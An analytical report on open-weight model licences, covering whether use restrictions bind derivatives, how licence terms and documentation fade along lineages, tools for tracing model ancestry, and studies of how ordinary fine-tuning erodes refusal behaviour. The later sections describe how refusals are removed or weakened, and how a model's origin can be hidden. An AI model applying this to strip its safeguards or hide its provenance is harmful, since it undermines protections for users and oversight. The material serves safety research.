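Some developers try to combine a permissive licence with restrictions on use by publishing a separate use policy. Alibaba does this with Qwen, whose models made up 19.2% of Chae and colleagues' sample. Most Qwen models are under Apache 2.0, and Alibaba's usage policy is on its website, but neither the model cards nor the licence mentions it.

Chae and colleagues argue that the licence will often override such a policy. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and modify the work and sets out in full what people must do when they redistribute it. It does not allow for a further condition excluding certain users. A user whom Alibaba accused of breaking the policy could reply that Alibaba had already given permission. The user may also never have seen the policy, and Chae and colleagues note that American courts are generally sceptical of terms that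 people can reach only through a link and never clearly accept.

A policy has more force when the developer also runs the model. According to a reply to Dawid_M in *GEMMA API. Important question*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google's service terms and use policy apply to people who use Gemma 4 through Google's servers, not to those who download the weights. Google can close the account of someone who breaks these rules, but a person who downloads the same model under Apache 2.0 doesn't have an account for Google to close.

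Intermediaries can add to the confusion. For one Google model it hosts, NVIDIA lists its own trial terms and open model licence, then Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the Gemma use policy as "additional information". Few users could tell which of these takes precedence.

Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 that includes the use policy in the licence itself. This would remove the contradiction and give people better notice of the policy, but the licence would no longer be open source. Enforcing it would still depend on the legal premises below.

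### What a developer would have to establish

The case for enforcing a use restriction against a derivative has five premises:

1. Copyright or a contract protects the weights.
2. The derivative falls within that protection.
3. The use restriction is a binding condition.
4. The restriction binds recipients who never dealt with the developer.
5. The developer can detect breaches and pursue them.

For copyleft software all five are usually true, though detection can be hard. For models every one of them is open to challenge.

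Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley dispute the first premise in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025). American copyright protects only what a human author created, and an automatic process sets the weights. People choose the training data and the network's design, but nobody decides what any of the 8 billion numbers in a Granite model should be. Henderson and Lemley conclude that weights are largely not copyrightable, so it is unclear whether there is anything to license. Michael Dolan, who oversees OpenMDW at the Linux Foundation, seems to agree. He told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data".

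A developer could compare itself to a photographer, who owns the copyright in a picture by choosing the framing and light, without placing each speck of colour. The comparison is reasonable, and Chae and colleagues say there is no settled precedent. But a photographer can largely foresee the picture, whereas no developer could foresee the weights. If Henderson and Lemley are right, use restrictions would fail, and so would copyleft for weights and even the MIT licence's requirement to keep the copyright notice.

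The developer could rely on contract instead. Meta's licence takes effect when a person clicks "I Accept" or uses the model, and a click is good evidence of agreement. Henderson and Lemley argue that federal copyright law may override contract claims that would recreate copyright where none exists. They think restrictions on harmful use are less likely to be overridden than bans on building competing models, but they still consider both doubtful.

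If a court does find copyright in the weights, whether it extends to a derivative depends on how the derivative was made. A quantised model is close to a straight copy, and a fine-tune keeps the structure and most of the information of the original. An adapter is a harder case because its file contains none of the original weights but is useless without them. A distilled model that started from random weights contains nothing of the original except learned behaviour. Google's terms for Gemma cover distillation by counting a model as a derivative if its maker trained it on Gemma's outputs to perform similarly. A contract can define derivatives that broadly, but it can't enlarge copyright, so the definition binds only people who have a contract with Google.

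The third premise again involves the distinction from *Jacobsen* between a condition and a promise. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit considered a rule against using bots to play the game World of Warcraft. It held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the term relates to one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. The rule against bots did not, so breaking it was only a breach of contract. A ban on using a model for fraud looks a lot like the rule against bots. This precedent is especially awkward for Meta and Google because both their licences send disputes to courts in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

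Developers could try to avoid this problem by granting permission to copy the weights only to people who obey the policy. A judge might still doubt that a ban on fraud has enough to do with copying. The Llama licence's duties to pass on the licence text and to use a particular name are easier to enforce because they regulate distribution, which copyright reserves to the owner. A court would therefore enforce those duties most readily, and the ban on harmful use is among the licence's weakest terms.

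Copyleft is best at reaching strangers because copyright binds everyone, whereas a contract normally binds only the people who made it. Gemma's flow-down clause is meant to create a chain in which Google binds Ben and Ben must bind Cara. If Ben drops the terms, Google has a claim against Ben but perhaps none against Cara, who agreed to nothing and may not know that Google has terms. Google answers that its terms cover Gemma "regardless of the source that you obtained it from" and that anyone who uses the model accepts them. That argument works against a large company that knew about the terms, but it is much less convincing against someone who downloaded a renamed third-generation model with an MIT label.

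To enforce a licence, the developer also has to find the breach. Chae and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models, unlike providers of closed ones, often have no practical way to monitor use. A person who runs one of Meta's models at home to write fraudulent emails leaves no record with Meta, and the maker of a published uncensored model may be anonymous or abroad.

A licence can work even without lawsuits. Companies with legal departments tend to obey terms because a breach could be costly, whether or not the terms would hold up in court. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights*, a law firm's guide for such companies, advises them to check the licence before deploying a model and to look into the licensing history of any weights modified by others. A use restriction may therefore deter a bank from a questionable application. It probably does less to deter the people most likely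 to misuse a model, since they are the least likely to consult a lawyer first.

### The Cursor and Rakuten disputes

Two public disputes in March 2026 tested these premises. On 19 March, Cursor, an American company that makes a coding tool, launched Composer 2 and presented it as its own model. Cursor had built it from Kimi K2.5, one of Moonshot's open-weight models. K2.5 had an MIT licence with an added requirement that large commercial products display Kimi's name. Tech Newsday's *Cursor’s Composer 2 launch sparks scrutiny over undisclosed model foundation* reports that Cursor's revenue was above the licence's threshold of $20 million a month, that its interface didn't mention Kimi, and that Moonshot at first raised concerns about a possible breach.

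Moonshot soon became friendlier. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, it congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under "an authorized commercial partnership". eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* quotes Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger as conceding that not mentioning Kimi from the start was "a miss".

Moonshot got its credit within days, but mostly because of publicity, so the case shows little about the strength of the licence. According to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026), the origin came out only after Moonshot employees investigated the model. Cursor relied on permission from a commercial arrangement through Fireworks, which an anonymous hobbyist would not have. It's also unclear whether that arrangement excused Cursor from displaying the name, since the extra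 clause in the K2 licence contains no exception for partners. Four months later, Moonshot included an exception in the K3 licence for anyone who uses the model through its certified partners.

The dispute also raised the second premise without settling it. In a post that Dataconomy reproduces, Cursor's Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. Composer 2 began with Moonshot's weights, but some might conclude from this split that it had become mostly Cursor's work. Neither company asked a court how much further training it takes before a licence stops applying.

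The Japanese company Rakuten ran into similar trouble with Rakuten AI 3.0, which it released on 17 March under Apache 2.0 as part of a government-backed programme. In its announcement, Rakuten (2026) credited "the best from the open source community" but did not name a base model. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) recounts that within hours, developers found that the configuration file listed DeepSeek V3 as the model type. KOCPC, a technology blog, reports that Rakuten had removed DeepSeek's MIT licence file and, after the criticism began, added a notice file.

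The terms Rakuten had to follow depend on which version of V3 it used. For the March 2025 version or a later one, the MIT licence required little more than keeping DeepSeek's copyright notice. The original version, from December 2024, came with the use restrictions and the flow-down clause. If Rakuten used that version, releasing the result under plain Apache 2.0 would have removed a safety term that DeepSeek required every distributor to pass on. The public argument, however, was about credit and national pride.

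The same thing happened in September, when the Saudi company HUMAIN released what it called a "100% Saudi Model". Commenters noticed that its size exactly matched MiniMax M3, a Chinese model, and Huxiu reports that a HUMAIN representative then confirmed the connection. Outsiders can evidently catch a well-known company that relabels a large model, because the configuration file and parameter counts reveal the relabelling, but they have no comparable way to see what people do with a model in private.

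### Whether anyone has enforced a safety restriction

No developer is known to have gone to court to enforce a safety restriction against a derivative. Henderson and Lemley found that people regularly break model terms and that developers had suspended some accounts on their own platforms, but that none had sought damages or an injunction. Their 2025 article can't rule out a later case, and private letters or takedown requests would be easy to miss.

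Meta has used copyright to control who gets its weights. In March 2023, when it was giving the first Llama model's weights only to approved researchers, it sent GitHub a takedown notice about a tool for downloading the leaked weights. The notice was an attempt to limit access to the original model and did not concern the safety of derivatives.

In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had fine-tuned an early Llama model into a tool for military intelligence. Meta told Reuters that the use was unauthorised and broke its policy, which forbade military use. But Meta could not recall the weights, and a lawsuit against researchers at Chinese military institutes would have had little prospect of success.

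Uncensored versions of Llama are easy to find on Hugging Face, where people publish them openly in breach of Meta's rule against removing safety measures. Their names often begin with "Llama", as Meta's branding rule requires.

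## How licence terms and documentation fade along real lineages

People can only follow a use restriction if they can find it, whether or not a court would enforce it. Some restrictions are hard to find from the start. Chae and colleagues counted a use policy for 21.2% of the 500 most downloaded models. That share would have been about 40% if Qwen's model cards had mentioned Alibaba's use policy. So for roughly one in five of these models, the card left out the policy before anyone made a derivative.

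Nearly every model in that sample had a card, and 75.2% had some safety-specific content. But Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often give general warnings about harmful content without explaining what the developer tested. Meta's and Google's cards covered safety more than Qwen's did. A model's popularity was almost unrelated to how much its card covered.

Less popular models have less information on their pages. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined 317,133 language models and found that uploaders had left more than half of the licence fields blank.

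### The half-life of a visible restriction

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured what happens to restrictions further down a lineage. In October 2025 they collected the public records of 2,142,823 models on Hugging Face and reconstructed 1,033,781 parent-child links from metadata, model cards and model names. They wrote a program that searches licence texts for prohibitions near words such as "surveillance" or "malware". In a test on 200 common licence texts, it found 91% of those with use restrictions and raised few false alarms.

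They started from 1,916 source models, each with a visible use restriction and no recorded parent. These had 133,812 descendants within ten generations. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction fell with each generation, and an exponential curve fits the decline closely (R² = 0.98). For a model *h* generations from its source, the curve is:

share still showing a restriction = 2^(−*h*/1.31)

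The 1.31 in the formula is the half-life, the number of generations it takes for half of the restrictions to disappear from view. According to the formula, 59% remain visible after one generation, 35% after two, 20% after three and 7% after five. About 41% of the remaining restrictions disappear with each generation.

This count is generous because Xu and colleagues used the standard text of a known licence when a page named the licence but had no licence file. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, audited 4,077 models with MIT, Apache or BSD labels and found that 95.8% did not include the licence text. Models with restrictive licences may include it more often, but requiring the full text would probably reduce the number of restrictions counted as surviving.

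### Why restrictions vanish faster than licences change

An earlier measurement seems to contradict the short half-life. Laufer and colleagues found that licences differed in only 14.98% of 320,065 parent-child pairs. If restrictions disappeared only through licence changes at that rate, 85% would survive one generation and 61% would survive three, giving a half-life of about 4.3 generations.

Blank licence fields probably account for most of the gap. Xu and colleagues treat a model with no usable licence information as having lost the restriction. Laufer and colleagues never say outright what they do with blanks. However, they describe a change as a case where the parent has one licence and the child has another, which suggests that they left out pairs with a blank on either side. Their number of pairs points the same way, since it is less than a third of the number of links that Xu and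 colleagues found a few months later. (Xu and colleagues also looked for links in more places, so blanks can't explain all of that difference.)

On this reading the two results are compatible. If a fraction *k* of derivatives have a licence label, and 85% of those keep the parent's licence, then the share of restrictions that survive one generation is 0.85*k*. This equals 59% if *k* is about 0.69, which means about three in ten derivatives would have to have a blank licence field. That is plausible, because the blank rate was 15% in Chae and colleagues' top 500 and over 50% in Ajibode and colleagues' much larger set. The calculation is rough because it applies the average rate of change to restrictive licences, which people may replace more often than permissive ones. If they do, a smaller share of blanks would explain the same loss.

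Merged models also suggest that people more often say nothing about licence terms than deliberately change them. Xu and colleagues looked at 3,304 merges with at least one restricted parent. The maker chose a permissive licence for 6.6% of merges with both restricted and unrestricted parents, and for 4.5% of those with only restricted parents. Having an unrestricted parent may make people slightly more likely to drop a restriction, but few did so openly in either group.

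People who switch licences mostly choose ones with fewer restrictions. Laufer and colleagues found an order for the 20 most common licences in which 84% of the changes went from a higher licence to a lower one. Gemma's licence comes first, followed by two of the Llama licences. People who replace Gemma's licence most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which drops both Google's use restrictions and the duty to pass them on. The pattern has exceptions, since a responsible AI licence and a non-commercial licence both rank below Apache 2.0. Some of the 15% is also harmless, such as a change from MIT to Apache.

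### Shorter model cards

Documentation shrinks too: in Laufer and colleagues' data, the parent's model card is on average about twice as long as the child's, a difference of about 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". These phrases appear in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges or quantised copies, so they probably come from fine-tuning software that writes a card for the user.

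A model card's length is only a crude measure of how much information a reader loses. A reader who follows the reference in IBM's Granite 3.2 card to its parent's card misses nothing, while a long card copied from the parent may no longer describe the model. Laufer and colleagues did not check whether safety warnings survived. But a card that software fills in is unlikely to repeat what the original developer learned about the model's failures, and Chae and colleagues list this "documentation decay problem" among those that need a technical solution.

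### From models to applications

Many people only encounter a model inside an application, which adds another step at which terms can disappear. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, took 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, searched GitHub for Python code that named them, and analysed the code to confirm that it used them. They compared each model's licence with the application's. Apparently like Laufer and colleagues, they counted only links where they knew both licences, of which there were 362,424.

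The two licences conflicted in 128,568 of these links, or 35.5%. In 84.9% of the conflicts, the model had a machine-learning licence, which often restricts use, and the application had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of links from models with machine-learning licences led to an application with the same type of licence.

This doesn't mean that a third of the applications broke the law. Someone who publishes an application under the MIT licence is licensing their own code, which may download Llama from Hugging Face when it runs. Llama stays under Meta's licence. Jewitt and colleagues count this as a conflict because machine-learning licences commonly require applications to include the original terms, but the wording of the licence determines whether that requirement covers an application that doesn't contain the weights. The conflict rate also depends heavily on the compatibility rules, falling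 to 3.2% under the European Union's rules and to 1.1% under those of an earlier research team. These lower rates are probably too low, because rules written for ordinary software overlook use restrictions. The study does establish that an application's licence hardly ever mentions restrictions on the model it uses.

Neglect seems to explain more of this than opposition to the restrictions. According to Jewitt and colleagues, 86.4% of the conflicts would be resolved if the application's developer chose a different licence. Permissive notices also disappear, though they take almost no effort to keep. In the permissive-washing audit by Jewitt and colleagues, only 5.75% of applications built on models with a licence text and a copyright notice preserved the notice. A developer who wants a safety term to last therefore has to allow for people who don't object to it but never think about it.

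### The governance horizon

Xu and colleagues also asked whether an outsider could work out from public records which restrictions apply to a model. They count a model as unauditable if its own licence or any ancestor's is unknown, or if it merges restricted and unrestricted parents without enough evidence to settle which terms apply. The governance horizon is the first generation at which 20% of models or fewer are auditable. They put it at seven generations, where 9% are auditable.

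The auditable share falls unevenly across generations. It is 38% after one generation, rises above 50% at some points between the second and fourth, and falls to 26% at the sixth. If each generation only lost information, the share could never rise. Selection probably explains the rise. The first generation includes all the experiments that people uploaded and abandoned, while a third-generation model has a parent that somebody thought worth building on, and such parents probably have better model pages.

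This makes the horizon sensitive to the threshold. It stays at seven generations with a threshold of 10% and falls to six at 30%, but at 40% it is only one, because the share drops below 40% at the first step. That first drop also matters more in practice than later ones, because only 7% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample went to models with two or more rounds of derivation, so very few people will ever use a seventh-generation model.

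The definition also accounts for part of the result. One unlabelled ancestor makes all its descendants unauditable, however clear their own pages are, and deeper models have more ancestors. Xu and colleagues treat a licence as known only if it restricts harmful uses or is on a list of permissive licences, so the Granite scheduling adapter would apparently count as unlabelled even though it clearly states a CC BY-SA licence.

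The half-life and the horizon aren't fully consistent either. According to the formula, 59% of first-generation models still show a restriction, and nearly all of those should be auditable, yet the auditable share is only 38%. One reason is that the half-life is based on pairs of a source and a descendant, so a merged model with several restricted ancestors counts several times, whereas the horizon counts each model once. The 59% is therefore best treated as a rough figure.

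Xu and colleagues argue that this collapse is specific to open-weight models, using PyPI, the main repository of Python packages, for comparison. They start from GPL-licensed packages and follow the packages that depend on them, scoring each licence from 0 for permissive to 1 for strong copyleft. The average score falls to 0.53 after one step and 0.42 after two, then stays between 0.30 and 0.42 through the fifth step.

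The comparison is weaker than it looks because the score measures how strict a licence is, not whether anyone can find it. Xu and colleagues also excluded packages with no identifiable licence, although missing licences account for much of the loss among models. The first step is about as steep for Python packages as for models, and the later plateau may partly reflect packages whose developers chose copyleft for their own reasons. Python packages do seem to be better labelled, since the permissive-washing audit cites earlier research that found incomplete licences in 13.43% of them. The two ecosystems probably do differ, but this comparison can't show by how much.

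A missing notice also doesn't end a legal duty. Xu and colleagues state that the horizon describes what the public can see, not what people owe. If Google's terms bind the maker of a third-generation Gemma derivative, which is doubtful for other reasons, they do so even if someone in the second generation left a field blank. But that maker can hardly comply with terms they have never seen, and an outsider can't tell whether they don't know the terms or are ignoring them.

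### Filling in the blanks

Hugging Face could require or supply the missing licences. Xu and colleagues simulated three rules for models without a usable one. Two rely on inheritance. Under one of these, the model takes the strictest licence among its ancestors, and under the other it takes their licence only if they all agree. The third rule, mandatory declaration, requires every model to have a stated licence. In the simulation, a model without a usable licence inherits its ancestors' terms if there are any, and otherwise the platform treats it as restricted. The table shows the average horizon, in generations, over 500 runs for each level of coverage.

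| Share of unlabelled models the rule reaches | Inherit the strictest licence | Inherit if ancestors agree | Mandatory declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 25% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 8.4 | 19.8 |
| 100% | Over 30 | Over 30 | Over 30 |

Partial coverage achieves little because a single unlabelled ancestor leaves a model's record incomplete. If a model has five unlabelled ancestors, a rule that reaches half of all unlabelled models has about a 3% chance of reaching all five, and a rule that reaches three quarters has about a 24% chance. The averages at 75% coverage are also unstable. For mandatory declaration, the horizon ranged from 8 generations to more than 30, depending on which models the rule happened to reach.

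Inheritance rules also fail for models with no licence and no recorded parent, which Xu and colleagues call orphans. If someone merges an orphan with a Llama derivative, the rules can trace Meta's terms through one parent, but there is no licence to copy from the other. The merged model and everything made from it therefore remain unauditable. Stricter enforcement can't help, because the missing information was never in the public record. Orphans don't block inheritance completely, since even the inheritance rules push the horizon past 30 generations at full coverage, but the models that depend on orphans stay unresolved.

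Mandatory declaration resolves orphans by giving them a licence, whatever their real ancestor's licence was. The simulation counts any labelled model as auditable, even if the label is wrong. An orphan whose real ancestor was under Apache 2.0 would count as restricted. Real uploaders who had to fill in the field might pick Apache 2.0, since licences already drift that way. The record would then look complete but still lack the original restriction.

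Another option is to predict the missing licences, which Ajibode and colleagues did by training classifiers on models' tags and the names of the settings in their configuration files. The predictions raised the number of lineage chains with traceable licences from 60,965 to 131,356, while the share of licence patterns with an incompatibility rose only from 34.8% to 36.8%. This small rise might mean that the chains already traceable are fairly typical, or it may instead reflect the training data, since classifiers that learned from labelled models would tend to reproduce the same patterns. A predicted licence is also only a guess at what the uploader would have written, and nobody has granted it.

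### Recovering ancestry from the weights

Examining the model itself is a more reliable way to find an orphan's origin. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an estimate that over 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and presents a tool that looks for one. The tool samples weights at fixed positions, reading about 100 to 300 megabytes of a 15-gigabyte model, and compares them with samples from 37 base models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative stays very close to its parent, while models trained separately look unrelated even if they have the same design. For example, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to the original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

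Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 models whose parentage the publishers had documented, with eight candidate parents for each. It picked the right parent every time and reported no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. This is a good result, but the test was small, and the result is still compatible with a true false-match rate of nearly 3%. Even a rate of 1% would produce about 20,000 false matches if someone checked two million unrelated models against one candidate.

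The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Most merging methods come close to a weighted average of the parents, so the tool can solve for the proportions that best reproduce the merged model. For Monarch-7B, whose maker had published a recipe of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. But it needs a list of possible parents, and its estimates can be misleading if the true parent is missing from the list.

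Traces of a model's ancestry seem to last longer than its licence terms and documentation. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) detected ancestry by combining changes in the weights with changes in behaviour. Their method recognised 97% of true relationships in a Llama family and 99% in a Qwen family, with false positive rates of 2% and 1%. In a family of small image classifiers, similarity scores peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent, while unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. The signal was therefore still clear after three generations, by which point only about 20% of use restrictions are visible in Xu and colleagues' data.

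Some models are available only through a company's service, so outsiders can't inspect the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to infer a model's parent from the probabilities that models assign to given texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and later generations inherit part of the increase. If model B fits one set of examples much better than model A does, and fits the others about equally well, A is probably B's parent. The method identified the correct parent 74% of the time when the researchers used the actual training examples, compared with about 17% for random guesses in a family of seven models. It assumes that the investigator knows all the fine-tuning tasks and has every intermediate model, and that no models have been merged, but real lineages often don't meet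 these conditions.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can rearrange its weights without changing its behaviour, which defeats most but not all of modelDNA's signals. They can also distil the model into a new network, which leaves no inherited weights to find. Shang and colleagues could still link 76% of good distilled copies of an image classifier to the original, but only 36% of poor ones.

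Even a correct match may not reveal which terms apply. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't always determine whether a model comes from version 0.1 or version 0.3 of Mistral 7B, because the two are so similar. Someone investigating Rakuten AI 3.0 would also need to know which of two DeepSeek V3 releases it came from to determine whether Rakuten had dropped a restriction.

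## Whether refusal behaviour survives ordinary fine-tuning

Refusal behaviour is in the weights, so unlike licence terms and model cards, it doesn't need anyone to pass it on. But fine-tuning can weaken it even when whoever is fine-tuning the model doesn't want to remove it and the training data contain nothing harmful.

Most research on this problem goes back to Qi and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They found that people could accidentally damage a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ordinary, harmless data. They likened the effect to catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill while learning a new one.

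Researchers usually measure how much fine-tuning weakens refusal by giving a model the same list of harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and having another AI model judge the answers. They call the share of requests that get a harmful answer the "attack success rate". Many of these tests use only direct requests, with no attempt to trick the model, so "harmful-response rate" is a better name.

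### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer that begins "I'm sorry" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that begins "Sure, here are" probably won't. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) cites earlier research that found the effects of safety training concentrated in these first few tokens. It also cites a study in which researchers nearly eliminated refusals in 13 open models by removing a single direction, a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Others have since argued that refusal involves several directions or a more spread-out pattern. Even so, refusal seems to depend on a fairly small part of what the model computes.

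Safety training also leaves in place the model's ability to write about weapons or fraud, which it learned from its original training data. The safety training only taught it to refuse such requests.

Fine-tuning then optimises something else. In the supervised kind, training adjusts the weights to minimise this quantity:

loss = −(average of log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the new examples)

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives the desired answer *y* to the prompt *x*. If the examples are maths problems, the loss depends only on how likely the model is to write the correct solutions. Suppose an update makes the model slightly better at algebra and much more willing to explain how to make a bomb. The loss goes down, so nothing in the training corrects the second change.

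Some fine-tuning updates will alter weights that refusals depend on, because the same weights are used for many tasks. The examples also encourage compliance, since nearly all of them show a request followed by a cooperative answer. If the model was only slightly more likely to begin its reply to a given harmful request with "I'm sorry" than with "Sure", a small general shift towards cooperation can make "Sure" more likely.

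*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals because the usual training objective does nothing to preserve them. A 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model that had been given safety training had a harmful-response rate of 66.0% after it was fine-tuned on 5,000 maths problems. In another run, the fine-tuning data included 250 of the safety examples, and the model was penalised for departing from its earlier outputs on them. The rate was then 0.5%, and the model still learned maths, solving 22.0% of the test problems instead of 24.8%.

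### Where researchers disagree

Alssum and colleagues, like Qi and colleagues, treat the damage as forgetting. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, think this is misleading. They think the fine-tuned model still recognises a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that recognition into a refusal.

One study fine-tuned a Llama model on 100 harmless examples and measured how sensitive its refusals were to small changes in the weights. In one part of the final layer, this sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2, compared with 1.2 in a similar test on science questions. The study also examined what the model was inclined to say at each layer, and found that the tendency to refuse still grew through the later layers, but the tendency to comply grew earlier and ended up stronger.

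Copying the final layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This does little to show where the damage is, because the final layer's output almost completely determines the next token. Copying it should restore nearly all of the preference wherever the damage is.

The model probably kept most of its knowledge of which requests are harmful through fine-tuning, because its refusals were easy to restore. Ten safety examples were enough to return the harmful-response rate to zero after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Ten examples are probably too few to teach a model that knowledge from scratch. Guo and colleagues also made the model begin its answers with an apology, which cut the rate from 59.6% to 2.1% in a version that had received a lot of extra safety training. This is weaker evidence,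 because a model may continue any apology as a refusal, even if the request was harmless.

Another explanation is that particular training examples cause the damage. Some harmless examples push the weights in nearly the same direction as harmful ones, and earlier researchers showed that fine-tuning on these alone does severe damage. Guo and colleagues instead fine-tuned on the 100 examples that pushed least in that direction. The harmful-response rate still rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%. Choosing data carefully can therefore reduce the damage, but it doesn't prevent it.

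Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked the weights throughout training, not just at the start and end. They first trained one copy of a model on harmful data, which gave them a "danger direction" in the space of possible weights. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples and found that its weights drifted steadily in that direction. They agree that some examples contribute much more than others, and score each example by how far it moves the weights in the danger direction.

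These accounts conflict less than the papers suggest. The quick recovery is evidence against literal forgetting after a short fine-tune. But Guo and colleagues found that general knowledge had also declined after 5,000 examples, which they attribute to catastrophic forgetting. The drift that Wang and colleagues describe could be what disturbs the last layers. The main open disagreement is whether the important changes are concentrated in those layers or spread across the network, which matters mostly to people trying to design a repair.

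### How much refusals weaken in controlled experiments

The results depend heavily on the fine-tuning method. The table shows the results when Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-following models on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Harmful-response rate | MMLU score |
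|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| | 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| | 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| | 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | None | 7.3% | 74.3% |
| | 100 examples, all weights | 63.6% | 69.7% |
| | 100 examples, LoRA | 4.5% | 74.2% |
| | 5,000 examples, all weights | 57.9% | 50.6% |
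| | 5,000 examples, LoRA | 9.1% | 71.7% |

Training on 100 harmless examples, with only about 25 updates to the weights, can remove most of a model's refusals. But the same training lowered Llama's MMLU score by 13.6 points, and with 5,000 examples Llama did barely better than guessing. Someone who got that result would probably notice and change the settings before publishing the model.

The LoRA runs are closer to what a competent maker would release, and they did much less harm. With 100 examples, both models became slightly safer. With 5,000, Qwen was nearly unchanged, while Llama's harmful-response rate rose to 44.8%. That Llama result is the most worrying in the table because the model lost only about 3 points on MMLU, so its maker would have no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

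LoRA doesn't always limit the damage. Alssum and colleagues used it too, and their model's harmful-response rate was 66.0% after training on maths, 46.4% after coding and only 6.2% after learning to label film reviews as positive or negative. The labels are probably too short to teach the model much about how to open an answer to an ordinary request. These numbers may overstate the risk to a commercial model, because Alssum and colleagues did the safety training themselves with 10,000 examples, and a large developer's safety training may be more thorough.

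Other experiments found smaller changes. *SafeGene* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised the average harmful-response rate across five model families and four tasks from 32.21% to 39.91%. The models answered almost a third of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, so they had less refusal behaviour to lose. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the rate for a 1.7-billion-weight model with ordinary safety training rose from under 3% to 14.16%.

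Chance also affects the outcome. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compares five models fine-tuned in similar ways on the same data and finds that their harmfulness varied, so one run does not reliably predict the next. The paper also notes that refusal rates can miss part of the damage. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini still refused most of the test requests, but some of its answers contained threats and insults that the original model had not produced.

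### Derivatives in public use

In all these experiments the researchers did the fine-tuning themselves. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) tested models that other people had made and published. In January 2026, Han and Takahashi searched Hugging Face for models with 1 to 2 billion weights and many derivatives. Four families had 2,688 derivatives between them, and 1,298 of these had pages with keywords about fine-tuning or safety. They used an AI model to check whether each page documented the task, method, training data and safety measures, then picked a varied set by hand from the better documented models.

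They kept two families for testing, with eight models related to Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and four to Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B. They compared each model with the developer's own instruction-following version on 15 public benchmarks. Three of the twelve are not ordinary fine-tunes. One is Meta's base model before it was trained to follow instructions, one had its refusals deliberately removed, and one was trained on harmful data. The table shows the other nine. A positive number in the third column means the derivative responded more safely than the developer's version, and one in the last column means it answered more harmless requests.

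| Derivative | Purpose | Change in safety score (points) | Change in harmless requests answered (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vikhr-Instruct (Llama) | Step-by-step answers | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| APIGen-FC (Llama) | Calling software tools | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| CyberXP Agent (Llama) | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| code-instruct (Llama) | Programming | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| Instruct-v2-FC (Llama) | Calling software tools | −5.7 | −1.7 |
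| Aegis-SFT-DPO (Llama) | Conversation | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Calling software tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |
| DynaGuard (Qwen) | Checking content against rules | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Sushi-Coder (Qwen) | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |

Six of the nine derivatives became less safe and three became safer, one of them by a negligible amount. A derivative's purpose is a poor guide to the result, since the three models for calling software tools range from −5.7 to +18.5. Safety notes on the model cards were also a poor guide. Aegis-SFT-DPO was trained on a content-safety dataset but has the largest safety loss in the table.

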